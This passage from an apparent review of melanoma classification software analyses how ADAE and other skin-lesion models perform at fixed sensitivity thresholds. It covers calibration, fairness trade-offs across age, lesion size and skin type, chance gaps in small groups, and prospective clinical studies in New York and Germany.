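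The results that Marchetti and colleagues report by lesion size look like a shift in scores. ADAE's AUROC was 0.82 both for lesions 3 to 6 millimetres wide and for wider ones. Its specificity was 49 percent and its sensitivity 91 percent for the smaller lesions, compared with 17 and 99 percent for the wider ones. Two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.82, one for melanomas and one for other lesions, reproduce this pattern if the wider lesions score about 0.9 standard deviations higher. At the thresholds that match the two specificities, the curves also give sensitivities of 91 and 99 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the observed sensitivities depend on only three missed melanomas, two of 22 among the smaller lesions and one of 72 among the wider ones.

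In this model, setting separate thresholds for wide and small lesions, each at 95 percent sensitivity, would give both groups a specificity of about 36 percent. Specificity would rise by 19 points for wide lesions and fall by 13 for small ones. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on why wide lesions score higher, which is a question about calibration.

### Where calibration comes in

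Calibration depends on the values of the scores, while a threshold set by sensitivity depends only on their order. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains that calibration within groups is a property of the score itself, regardless of the decisions later made with it.

Suppose a classifier overestimates every patient's odds of melanoma by a factor of two. A lesion with a true risk of 5 percent gets a score of 9.5 percent, and one with a true risk of 20 percent gets 33 percent. If the developer sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of melanomas, the threshold rises with the scores, and every lesion stays on the same side of it. Sensitivity and specificity therefore don't change in any group. The same is true of any other inflation that preserves the order of the scores.

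Dominique and colleagues found that ADAE overestimates risk on the 2020 contest images, and they take its 3,157 false positives there as further support. But at a threshold set to catch 95 percent of melanomas, halving every predicted risk would leave the same 3,157 false positives. They occur because ADAE ranks many benign lesions above some melanomas. Uniform overestimation would cause extra biopsies only if doctors used a fixed risk as the threshold, such as biopsying everything above 5 percent.

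Inflation that affects one group more than another is different, because it moves that group's lesions past the threshold. In the bell-curve model, with an AUROC of 0.857, a shift of half a standard deviation multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 2.1:

change in odds = e^(distance between peaks × shift) = e^(1.51 × 0.5) ≈ 2.1

If the scores are calibrated in group A and melanoma is equally common in both groups, a lesion in group B with a true risk of 10 percent gets a score of about 19 percent because of the shift. Correcting B's scores would then lead to the same decisions as raising B's threshold.

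ADAE's miscalibration seems to vary with age. Dominique and colleagues trained additional models to estimate each lesion's true risk and tested whether ADAE's scores differed from it in any subgroup. They then shuffled one patient characteristic at a time to see how much the result weakened. Apart from the score itself, age mattered most for both overestimates and underestimates, in the contest images and in the clinic lesions. Skin type did not stand out, but few of the lesions came from darker skin. The test can detect miscalibration and help locate it, but it doesn't measure how many extra biopsies older or younger patients would have.

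### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

If melanoma is more common in one patient group than in another, a classifier generally can't meet two desirable conditions at once: that a score of 20 percent means a 20 percent risk in every group, and that error rates are the same in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, using a short argument about averages.

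In a hypothetical example, group A has 100 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, and group B has 100 lesions, 10 of them melanomas. If the scores are calibrated in each group, they must add up to the number of melanomas, so A's scores total 20 and B's total 10. If melanomas average 0.6 in both groups, they account for 12 of the 20 points in A, leaving 8 points for 80 benign lesions, an average of 0.10. In B they account for 6 of the 10 points, leaving 4 for 90 benign lesions, an average of about 0.04. Benign lesions therefore score more than twice as high in A as in B, even though the classifier is calibrated in both groups.

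To make the benign averages equal, the developer would have to give up calibration or let the melanoma averages differ. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold together only if the disease is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect, with every melanoma scoring 1 and every other lesion 0. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. In their medical example, more women than men carry some disease, so any imperfect test for it must either misstate the risk for at least one sex, or give healthy people or carriers a higher average score in one sex than in the other.

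In the bell-curve model, suppose melanoma makes up 16 percent of lesions in A and 29 percent in B, and that melanomas look the same in both groups, as do benign lesions. The odds of melanoma are about 2.1 times as high in B, so calibrated scores must be half a standard deviation higher there. At A's threshold, B has 98 percent sensitivity and 26 percent specificity. A faulty shift in the scores produces the same figures, but here the scores are perfectly calibrated.

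Most or all of the lesion-size gap may reflect the higher risk of wide lesions. Of the lesions wider than 6 millimetres, 28 percent were melanomas, compared with 7 percent of those between 3 and 6 millimetres. By the same calculation, a calibrated score should be about 1.2 standard deviations higher for the wider lesions, and the apparent shift was about 0.9. Setting a higher threshold for wide lesions would even out the specificities by ignoring this difference in risk.

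Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a related result about positive predictive value. Her case was COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a high-risk label. The developer replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51 and 39 percent. In terms of melanoma, her equation is:

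false-positive rate = (melanomas ÷ non-melanomas) × ((1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value) × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value, the group with the lower proportion of melanomas must have a lower false-positive rate. Suppose melanoma makes up 16 percent of lesions in group A and 8 percent in group B. To match A's sensitivity of 95 percent and positive predictive value of 25 percent, B would need a specificity of 75 percent. If the scores for melanomas and benign lesions follow bell curves of equal width, that requires an AUROC of 0.95 in B, so the classifier would have to separate melanomas from benign lesions much better in B than in A. Equal positive predictive value is a separate requirement from calibration, as Chouldechova notes, because calibrated scores above the threshold can be distributed differently in each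 group.

These results do not rule out having both calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar show that this is sometimes possible with a single shared cut-off. In the earlier example, group A has 16 percent melanoma and group B has 29 percent. If lesions are flagged with 95 percent sensitivity and 45 percent specificity in each group, the actual share of melanomas in A is 25 percent among flagged lesions and 2 percent among unflagged ones. In B, the shares are 41 and 4 percent. Replacing the detailed scores with these shares makes the scores calibrated, and a shared cut-off of 10 percent reproduces the decisions.

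However, the method has a hidden double standard. On the original, more detailed scores, the biopsy threshold is about 5 percent risk in A and about 9.5 percent in B, so a lesion with a 7 percent risk is biopsied in A but not in B. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates generally require worse decisions than the available information allows, and that a positive result still means different things in the two groups. Their method also needs fairly informative data, because both requirements are easier to satisfy when the classifier separates each group's cases well.

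### Gaps that come from chance

All these comparisons assume that the clinic knows each group's true error rates. In a small group, the observed rates can be far off. The Marchetti study included only three melanomas from patients with type IV skin, and ADAE detected all three. Its observed sensitivity was 100 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, by the study's Wilson method, runs from 44 to 100 percent. When Dominique and colleagues ran the contest's third-placed entry on the same lesions, it detected two of the three, a sensitivity of 67 percent with an interval from 21 to 94 percent. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95 percent would miss at least one of three melanomas about 14 percent of the time.

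Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the observed difference between the best and worst groups will usually be above zero even when every group has the same true performance. The Marchetti study had 16, 57, 19 and 3 melanomas from skin types I to IV. If the true sensitivity were 95 percent in all four groups, the highest and lowest observed sensitivities would still differ by at least ten percentage points about half the time.

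Several images from one patient are likely to produce similar errors, which can also make a chance gap between groups look convincing. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among chest X-ray patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. About half of the gaps in false-positive rate were still significant under a test that treated every image as independent. When they resampled whole patients instead, the share fell to 5 percent, the rate expected by chance. The Marchetti study had 603 lesions from 435 patients, so its groups contain somewhat less information than the same number of independent lesions would.

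Results for small groups also depend on details of the analysis. For type I skin, Marchetti and colleagues report a specificity of 20 percent and an AUROC of 0.75. Dominique and colleagues ran ADAE themselves on the same 46 lesions and report 49 percent and 0.86, but they list 19 false positives among 30 non-melanomas, which would make the specificity 37 percent. Neither set of figures is reliable enough to justify a separate threshold for people with type I skin.

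Gaps in specificity are easier to establish because there are usually many more non-melanomas than melanomas. A study needs roughly 95 non-melanomas per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 26 percent specificity. Finding the cause of a gap takes more data. Detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 takes about 90 melanomas and five times as many other lesions per group. Detecting the rise in sensitivity from 95 to 98 percent that accompanies a shift takes more than 400 melanomas per group. A study can therefore have enough data to show convincingly that one group has more false positives, but too little to show whether a new threshold would help.

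A classifier's sensitivity to melanoma may be unknown for patients with the darkest skin. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports on DERM, a commercial system for assessing skin lesions. Of 159 lesions on type V and VI skin, 94 had a final diagnosis, and none of those was a melanoma, so we can't tell from these data how many melanomas DERM would catch in these patients. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions, a specificity of roughly 44 percent.

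## Tests on archived images at a fixed sensitivity

An image archive lets researchers run several classifiers on the same lesions, set each one to the same sensitivity and count the false positives. Dominique and colleagues did this with a simple baseline and three entries from the 2020 ISIC contest (ADAE and the entries placed second and third). On the contest images, the three entries had nearly the same AUROC, but ADAE flagged hundreds more non-melanomas than either of the other two. On the lesions from the Marchetti study, ADAE flagged the fewest.

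The second-place entry combines fifteen networks, each trained five times. The third-place entry combines eight networks, each trained once, and unlike the second-place entry, it uses patient information. The baseline is a single small network trained only on the 2020 contest images, without the altered copies that developers usually add to make a network more robust.

### Equal AUROCs, unequal false positives

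The contest set has 261 melanomas and 10,721 other lesions. At 95 percent sensitivity, each classifier catches about 248 of the melanomas.

| Classifier, contest images | AUROC | False positives | Specificity | False positives per melanoma found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 0.949 | 3,157 | 71% | 12.7 |
| Second place | 0.949 | 2,469 | 77% | 10.0 |
| Third place | 0.953 | 2,294 | 79% | 9.3 |
| Baseline | 0.866 | 5,864 | 45% | 23.6 |

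ADAE and the second-placed entry have the same AUROC, but at 95 percent sensitivity ADAE produces 688 more false positives. Their ROC curves must therefore cross, with ADAE doing better at some other sensitivity. The contest ranked entries by AUROC, so the extra false positives at 95 percent sensitivity did not lower ADAE's rank. A clinic that wanted that sensitivity on these images would have done better with the third-placed entry, which catches as many melanomas as ADAE with 863 fewer false positives.

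That ranking is less certain than one might expect from counts in the thousands, because each threshold depends on the few melanomas with the lowest scores. In the bell-curve model, a new sample of 261 melanomas would typically move ADAE's specificity by about four points in either direction. If each classifier gave low scores to different melanomas, chance could easily produce gaps of six to eight points between them. They probably give low scores to many of the same ones, which would make the comparison more reliable, but Dominique and colleagues tested only the differences in AUROC for significance. The baseline trails every contest entry by at least 25 points, which is far too much for a few unusual melanomas to explain.

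Differences between patient groups were smaller. The next table gives false-positive rates calculated from the published counts. It omits the third-placed entry's rates by age because Dominique and colleagues list the same two counts for its age groups as for its sex groups.

| False-positive rate, contest images | Under 50 | 50 and over | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 31% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
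| Second place | 21% | 25% | 22% | 24% |
| Third place | – | – | 19% | 23% |
| Baseline | 57% | 52% | 53% | 56% |

The widest gap between age and sex groups is about five points, while ADAE and the third-placed entry are eight points apart overall. On these images, the choice of classifier therefore affects a patient's chance of a false positive more than the patient's age or sex does. The AUROCs didn't differ significantly between men and women in either age group. For patients under 50, ADAE's AUROC was 0.955 in women and 0.931 in men.

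Similar false-positive rates can lead to very different numbers of false positives per melanoma found if melanoma is more common in one group than another. Melanoma made up 1.3 percent of lesions from patients under 50 and 3.4 percent of those from older patients. ADAE produced about 25 false positives for each melanoma it found in the younger group and about 8 in the older one.

ADAE also flagged nearly the same share of non-melanomas in both age groups, which is odd because calibrated scores should be higher where melanoma is more common. In the bell-curve model, a calibrated classifier that flagged 31 percent of the younger patients' non-melanomas would flag about 47 percent of the older patients', but ADAE flagged 28 percent. It seems to give too little weight to age on these images, which fits the earlier finding that its miscalibration varies more with age than with any other patient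 characteristic.

### The order reverses in the clinics

Dominique and colleagues then ran the same four classifiers, without retraining, on the 603 lesions from the Marchetti study.

| Classifier, clinic lesions | AUROC | False positives | Specificity | Specificity under 65 | Specificity at 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 0.850 | 303 | 40% | 54% | 24% |
| Second place | 0.819 | 375 | 26% | 36% | 15% |
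| Third place | 0.704 | 457 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Baseline | 0.735 | 445 | 12% | 15% | 9% |

All four classifiers detected 91 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96 percent. That is the smallest number that meets a 95 percent target, so the thresholds were very probably chosen on these same lesions. If so, the table shows how well each classifier could perform with an ideal threshold, which no clinic would have in advance. That would also explain why ADAE's specificity is slightly higher here than the 37 percent Marchetti and colleagues observed with a threshold fixed beforehand.

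Using an ideal threshold helps when comparing classifiers because it removes the problem of thresholds that don't transfer. The reversal must therefore come from how well each classifier ranks the new lesions. AUROC fell by 0.10 for ADAE, 0.13 for both the second-placed entry and the baseline, and 0.25 for the third-placed entry.

Harder benign lesions probably account for much of the drop shared by all four classifiers, since ADAE's AUROC was about as low on the contest images that had a pathologist's diagnosis. Harder lesions alone don't explain why the third-placed entry lost twice as much as the baseline. Dominique and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning peculiarities of the contest data that don't hold elsewhere. Running all four classifiers on the pathology-confirmed contest images would help separate the two explanations. If the third-placed entry did well on those images,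 overfitting would look more likely.

ADAE's AUROC was 0.031 higher than the second-placed entry's (95 percent confidence interval 0.009 to 0.053). The third-placed entry, which had the highest AUROC in the contest set, did not differ significantly from the baseline. A developer who chose a classifier by its specificity at 95 percent sensitivity on the contest images, a more relevant measure than AUROC, would have picked the one that later had the lowest specificity in the clinics.

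### Older patients in the clinics

ADAE's specificity was 54 percent for patients under 65 and 24 percent for older patients. The difference by sex was smaller, at 44 percent for women and 35 percent for men. Specificity differed more between age groups than between ADAE and the second-placed entry, which was not the case on the contest images.

| ADAE, clinic lesions | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
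| Melanomas | 32 of 307 lesions | 63 of 296 lesions |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 97% |
| False positives | 127 of 275 | 176 of 233 |
| AUROC | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 26% |

Older patients had a higher false-positive rate and a slightly higher sensitivity, with nearly the same AUROC. This pattern suggests that ADAE scored older patients' lesions higher overall, although it missed only two melanomas in each age group, so the sensitivities are imprecise. The higher scores could be largely justified, because melanoma was twice as common in the older group. ADAE flagged 46 percent of the younger patients' non-melanomas and 76 percent of the older patients'. In the bell-curve model, a calibrated classifier with the same rate in younger patients would flag about 68 percent in older patients. Sun-damage spots and seborrheic keratoses, which ADAE often flags, could account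 for the remaining difference, but testing that would require results for each kind of lesion within each age group.

Setting a separate threshold for each age group, at 95 percent sensitivity, would shrink the specificity gap in the model to about 5 points, with 44 percent for younger patients and 39 percent for older ones. It would also raise the threshold for biopsy in older patients, who are at higher risk. Despite the lower specificity in the older group, an older patient with a flagged lesion was already more likely to have melanoma than a younger one. ADAE produced 2.9 false positives per melanoma found in the older group, compared with 4.2 in the younger.

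### Does ADAE "over-diagnose"?

In the clinic, ADAE had the fewest false positives of the four classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with Dominique and colleagues' view that it tends to "over-diagnose".

The two datasets also illustrate why overestimated risk doesn't explain false positives at a threshold set by sensitivity. The calibration test that Dominique and colleagues used gives one statistic for overestimation and another for underestimation. These were 127 and 8 on the contest images, a strong lean towards overestimation, and 9.3 and 9.5 on the clinic lesions, with no lean either way. If overestimation caused the false positives, ADAE's false-positive rate should have been lower in the clinics, but it was twice as high, at 60 percent compared with 29.

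Some of the overestimation may come from the way ADAE combines its networks. Dominique and colleagues also tested two of the networks individually, and their overestimation statistics on the contest images were only 21 and 17. The contest version of ADAE averages ranks, which would greatly overestimate risk if read as probabilities in a dataset where 2.4 percent of lesions are melanomas. If Dominique and colleagues used that version, their test partly measured the effect of converting to ranks.

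Only one of the two networks uses patient information. For that network, age was not a strong factor in overestimation on the contest images, so Dominique and colleagues suggested that patient information might help control age-related errors. But on the clinic lesions, age was again the most important patient characteristic for the same network. Comparing two networks from an ensemble is also a weak test, since they may differ in other ways.

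### Eight models with one shared threshold

Lotfinia and colleagues tested a broader set of dermatology models for performance gaps between groups, using 41,999 images from three public collections. They took eight existing image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to separate malignant from benign lesions. Six encoders were general-purpose, and two were built for dermatology.

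For each classifier, the researchers set the threshold so that 80 percent of the malignant images in a validation sample scored above it, then applied that threshold to every patient group in a separate test sample. They counted melanoma, basal and squamous cell carcinoma, and actinic keratosis, a sun-related growth that can develop into cancer, as malignant. These tests therefore used a lower sensitivity target and a broader disease category than the tests of ADAE.

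In all eight models, the false-positive rate and sensitivity differed significantly by age group (under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or older). In the median model, the age group with the highest false-positive rate had 32 more false positives per 100 benign images than the group with the lowest. The false-positive rate differed significantly between men and women in five models, and sensitivity did in seven. AUROC did not differ significantly by age, sex or skin type in any model.

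Lotfinia and colleagues also tested an encoder with random weights, which had not been trained on any images. A classifier trained on its output still had significant age gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate, so the gaps don't depend on the encoder having learned a bias in training. They more likely reflect the images and the patients. Cancers and actinic keratoses become more common with age, and a classifier that picks up any visible sign of ageing skin will tend to give older patients higher scores.

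The 32-point gap is not comparable with the 2-point gap between ADAE's age groups on the contest images, because Lotfinia and colleagues compared the extremes of four age bands, while Dominique and colleagues split patients at 50. Splitting at 50 puts a 51-year-old in the same group as an 85-year-old, which can hide most of a steady trend with age.

### Skin colour

Skin type made no significant difference to any measure in the Lotfinia study. The test sample had 2,394 images of skin types I and II, 1,917 of types III and IV, and 689 of types V and VI. With groups this size, a gap in AUROC had to exceed roughly 0.074 to reach significance in the median model, even before correction for testing several models. A smaller gap could still matter. In the bell-curve model, a fall in AUROC of 0.074, from 0.857 to 0.783, lowers specificity at 80 percent sensitivity from 75 to 60 percent, which adds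 15 false positives per 100 benign lesions.

The absence of a significant gap in false-positive rate is somewhat more informative. If about 600 of the 689 images from the darkest group show benign lesions, the analysis should usually have detected a difference of more than five or six percentage points. That is reassuring about large differences within these collections. But the analysis groups melanoma with other malignancies, so it provides little evidence about melanoma in dark skin. A model could miss more melanomas in types V and VI but detect more of the other cancers, leaving its overall sensitivity unchanged.

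Dominique and colleagues had even less data on skin type. The contest images have no skin type recorded, and none of the clinic lesions came from people with type V or VI skin. Their tests showed no significant difference in how well ADAE ranked lesions in type I and type II skin, and its AUROC was higher for type I among men, among women, and in both age groups. Yet they write in their discussion that ADAE ranked lesions significantly less well in type I skin than in type II.

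A Colombian dataset includes more patients with darker skin. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, tested five networks on 167 dermatoscope images from Bogotá. The networks had been trained on HAM10000, a widely used collection from Austria and Australia in which light skin outnumbers dark skin by about 20 to 1. For malignant lesions, all five had lower sensitivity and positive predictive value in skin types IV to VI than in types II and III.

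The lower precision means that a larger share of the flagged lesions were false positives. Morales-Forero and colleagues explain it as a greater tendency to mistake cancers for benign lesions, but that describes lower recall. Precision could be lower because the networks flag more benign lesions in darker skin or because cancer is rarer among the darker-skinned patients' lesions, so precision alone can't establish a gap in specificity.

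They also argue that the bias comes from the training data, because it appeared in all five network designs. But the five networks shared the same 167 test images as well as their training data. If the darker-skinned patients in Bogotá happened to have lesions that were harder to classify, all five networks would have done worse on them.

The size of a skin-colour gap also depends on how researchers divide skin tones into groups. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, measured skin tone from the pixels around each lesion instead of using Fitzpatrick types. They trained four network designs on HAM10000 and on BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona, and compared error rates across skin-tone groups. When they used six groups instead of three, the average gap in false-positive rate between the best and worst groups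 rose from 13.6 to 21.8 points, and the average gap in sensitivity rose from 20.9 to 28.6 points. Every network had wider gaps with six groups, on both collections.

Paxton and colleagues conclude that broad groups average out local differences and so may understate bias. This is possible, but finer groups would produce wider gaps even without bias. If the six groups are subdivisions of the three, each broad group's rate is an average of the rates inside it, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates cannot shrink when the groups are split. Smaller groups also have noisier rates. If there were no real differences, splitting three equal groups into six would roughly double the expected gap, and the observed gap grew by only 60 percent. A gap between groups means little without the number of groups, their sizes, and the gap expected by chance.

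Paxton and colleagues set no sensitivity target, so the networks in that study detected only 59 to 78 percent of the malignant lesions. The differences between groups in their results therefore don't show how the groups would differ at 95 percent sensitivity.

Measuring skin tone from pixels can be unreliable. Morales-Forero and colleagues note that lesions in people with dark skin often appear on lighter areas, such as the palms and soles, so a close-up can make a dark-skinned patient look light-skinned. Paxton and colleagues caution that the handling of colour and brightness in HAM10000 may also affect the measurement, and consider their BCN20000 results more reliable.

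### General-purpose models

People may well use large general-purpose AI models to read skin images. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) compared two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with a specialised network on 200 biopsied lesions. Lynch gave the two models an ordinary close-up and a dermatoscope image of each lesion, and asked them to choose among six diagnoses and decide whether the patient could safely go home without treatment or follow-up. The specialised network was Inception v3, a 2015 design that Lynch trained further on 68,011 skin images after removing all other photographs of the test patients.

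| Correct first-choice diagnoses | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Ordinary mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

Inception v3 was clearly the best at naming lesions, but these counts don't measure sensitivity or specificity. A model that labels a mole a seborrheic keratosis gets the diagnosis wrong but still correctly identifies the lesion as harmless, and a patient whose melanoma is labeled a basal cell carcinoma would still get a biopsy or treatment.

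A melanoma given the wrong diagnosis can still get a label that calls for action. GPT-6 Astra named 8 of the 30 melanomas correctly and labelled another 14 as basal cell carcinoma, so at least 22 had a label that calls for action. Inception v3 labelled 14 melanomas as moles or seborrheic keratoses and gave the remaining 16 other labels. By first-choice label alone, Inception v3 would have missed more melanomas than GPT-6 Astra, despite its better diagnostic accuracy.

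GPT-6 Astra's tendency also produces false positives, though. It labeled 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, and at least 13 of the extra ones must have been harmless, because there weren't enough misdiagnosed cancers and actinic keratoses to account for them all. Inception v3's top-scoring diagnosis doesn't have to decide the result either, because a threshold can be applied to its scores, and Lynch set one using other images. A fair comparison would hold sensitivity equal and count the harmless lesions each model flags.

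The same caution applies to a 2026 study by Anriot and colleagues, which compared doctors with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the model had a specificity of 94 percent, compared with 65 percent for physicians, but that expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity for malignant lesions. The model's higher specificity could partly come from a stricter threshold.

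### What archives leave out

Most of these tests don't include the hardest part of using a threshold, which is choosing it before the patients arrive. Dominique and colleagues seem to have set their threshold on the test images. Lotfinia and colleagues used separate validation images, but these came from the same collections as most of the test images, so the cameras and kinds of patients were much the same.

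The labels in an archive can also be wrong. Many benign lesions in the 2020 contest set have no pathologist's diagnosis, because nobody had reason to remove them. If a few are melanomas that doctors overlooked, a classifier that correctly flags them will be marked as producing false positives. Such errors could hardly explain thousands of false positives, but they could matter at the very low false-positive rates that screening would require.

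The makers of an archive also choose its mix of lesions. Lynch drew equal numbers of lesions that did and did not need attention. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it makes the positive predictive value meaningless for a clinic. Family doctors also can't use the share of melanomas in the contest set or the Marchetti study to estimate how common melanoma is among patients who come in with a worrying mole.

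A false positive on an archived image does not necessarily mean an unnecessary biopsy. In the Marchetti study, dermatologists had already decided to biopsy all 603 lesions, so ADAE's 303 false positives in the later test would have added no biopsies, and doctors might have avoided biopsying the 205 non-melanomas it classified correctly. The contest images include many lesions that a doctor would otherwise have left alone, and flagging one of these could lead to an unplanned biopsy. The archive contains the image and the diagnosis, but no record of what the doctor would have done with and without the score.

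## Prospective clinical studies with the threshold set in advance

A clinic has to choose its threshold before it knows which patients will come. Three studies have tested a melanoma classifier under roughly that condition: one by Marchetti and colleagues at a New York cancer centre, one by Heinlein and colleagues at German university hospitals, and one by a Swedish team in primary care. In all three, the classifier caught at least the intended share of melanomas, but specificity was only 37 to 67 percent.

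### ADAE in New York and New Jersey

Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE with a threshold fixed beforehand on the contest images. ADAE detected 96.8 percent of the 95 melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 37.4 percent of the 508 other lesions. It missed two of the 46 invasive melanomas and one of the 49 in situ. The researchers also tried thresholds set for other target sensitivities, and the measured sensitivity stayed close to the target across the whole range.

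A specificity of 37 percent is low, but these lesions were hard to classify because the dermatologists had already left out those they could clear by eye. The dermatologists estimated each remaining lesion's chance of melanoma before they saw ADAE's score, and their estimates had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.857 for ADAE. In the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.780 gives a specificity of only 29 percent at 95 percent sensitivity. Ranking the lesions by diameter alone gave an AUROC of 0.758, almost as high as the dermatologists', but this comparison doesn't count their skill in clearing the easier lesions.

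Ordinary moles produced the most false positives, about 140 of the 318, because there were 312 of them. ADAE flagged a much larger share of several rarer lesions: 94 percent of collision tumours (two different growths in one spot) without pigment-cell growths, 92 percent of actinic keratoses and 89 percent of atypical melanocytic proliferations. Pathologists struggle to classify this last group as benign or malignant, so about 25 of the false positives depend on how the study's reviewers settled an unclear pathology report.

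### Specificity by patient, site and doctor

ADAE's specificity varied widely within the study. The adjusted figures in the table allow for differences in age and sex.

| Group | Non-melanomas | Specificity | Adjusted specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 312 | 46% | 46% |
| 65 and over | 196 | 24% | 24% |
| Torso | 253 | 45% | 44% |
| Legs | 109 | 34% | 34% |
| Arms | 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Head and neck | 46 | 17% | 18% |
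| Up to 6 mm wide | 321 | 50% | 50% |
| Over 6 mm wide | 186 | 17% | 18% |
| Skin type I | 30 | 20% | 22% |
| Skin type II | 276 | 32% | 32% |
| Skin type III | 183 | 48% | 47% |
| Skin type IV | 19 | 47% | 47% |
| No visible sun damage nearby | about 78 | 60% | – |
| Sun-damaged skin nearby | about 430 | 33% | – |

After adjustment, the differences by age, site and size remained significant, as did the difference between skin types I and III. The differences between women (41 percent) and men (32 percent) and between skin types I and II were no longer significant.

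The adjustment does little to separate these causes. Marchetti and colleagues adjusted the comparisons only for age and sex, and did not adjust the one for sun damage at all. A wide brown spot on the sun-damaged scalp of a pale 75-year-old falls in the low-specificity group of every comparison, so the analysis can't show whether its width, its position or the sun damage makes ADAE flag it.

Specificity also ranged from 0 to 45 percent among the five dermatologists who contributed the most lesions. One of them supplied 389 of the 603 lesions, and ADAE cleared 165 of that doctor's 366 non-melanomas (45 percent). It cleared only 25 of the 142 non-melanomas from the other ten doctors (18 percent). The overall specificity of 37 percent combines these two results, and it would have been much lower if the busiest dermatologist had enrolled fewer patients. All three missed melanomas were among the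 26 from another doctor's patients.

### What lies behind the age gap

ADAE caught 97 percent of melanomas in both age groups, and its AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 65 and 0.83 for older ones. Equal sensitivity with lower specificity in older patients suggests that their harmless lesions look more like melanoma, but this alone should have lowered the AUROC further. If only the non-melanomas scored higher in older patients, by enough to cut specificity from 46 to 24 percent, the AUROC would be 0.75 under the bell-curve model. If all the scores were higher by the same amount, the AUROC would stay at 0.87 and sensitivity would rise to about 99 percent.

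The results fall between these two patterns. If the scores are modelled as two bell curves, the best fit has older patients' non-melanomas scoring about 0.6 standard deviations higher than younger patients', and their melanomas about 0.4 higher. That would be mostly a shift, with some extra overlap between melanoma and non-melanoma scores. The data are insufficient to tell which pattern is right, because ADAE missed only one melanoma in the younger group and two in the older, and the difference in AUROC is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.05.

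As in the later re-analysis of these images, older patients' higher risk could justify such a shift. Melanoma made up 10 percent of the younger patients' lesions and 23 percent of the older patients', and calibrated scores would lower the older group's specificity to 24 percent, the observed figure. The same reasoning applies to the head and neck, where 30 percent of lesions were melanomas, compared with 12 percent on the torso. ADAE's AUROC was 0.86 at both sites, and the calculation gives a specificity of 19 percent for the head and neck, close to the observed 17 percent.

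### Eight German hospitals

Heinlein and colleagues chose their looser target of at least 85 percent sensitivity because they considered it realistic for clinical practice. They applied the threshold from one hospital to 1,571 suspicious lesions that doctors had excised at seven others. This test was less strict than the New York one because the researchers ran ADAE after collecting the images, although the threshold and the results came from different patients.

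ADAE detected 602 of the 653 melanomas (92.2 percent) and correctly ruled out melanoma in 618 of the 918 other lesions (67.3 percent). The dermatologists who examined the patients detected 479 of the melanomas (73.4 percent) and correctly ruled out melanoma in 760 of the other lesions (82.8 percent). ADAE therefore detected 123 more melanomas but also produced 142 more false positives, which is a very good trade-off by the standards of the New York study.

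Some of that difference arises because ADAE and the dermatologists used different thresholds. Under the bell-curve model, ADAE would have caught roughly 82 to 84 percent of the melanomas at the dermatologists' specificity, still about ten percentage points more than they did. The comparison is also harsh on the dermatologists because their 73 percent is based on the diagnoses they recorded. They excised all the lesions, so the other 174 melanomas reached a pathologist too.

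Specificity was 30 points higher than in New York, and the lower sensitivity target explains about half the difference. At 97 percent sensitivity, ADAE's modelled specificity in Germany is a little above 50 percent. ADAE also ranked the German lesions better. Doctors there took six photographs of each lesion, and averaging the scores raised the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.916. The melanomas may also have been easier to detect, since more than a third were over 15 millimetres wide.

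Heinlein and colleagues suggest that doctors and ADAE would do better together, because at least one of them was right about 95.4 percent of the melanomas and 90.7 percent of the other lesions. No simple rule achieves both figures, because that would require knowing which one to believe when they disagree. Flagging a lesion whenever either one suspects melanoma gives 95.4 percent sensitivity but only 59.4 percent specificity, calculated from the published counts. Flagging it only when both do gives 90.7 percent specificity and 70.1 percent sensitivity.

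### Age, size and hospital in the German study

ADAE's specificity fell steadily with age, and the dermatologists' fell even more.

| Age | Melanomas / lesions | ADAE sensitivity | ADAE specificity | ADAE AUROC | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 14 / 177 | 100% | 78% | 0.97 | 96% |
| 35 to 54 | 109 / 372 | 95% | 69% | 0.93 | 86% |
| 55 to 74 | 287 / 571 | 91% | 67% | 0.91 | 81% |
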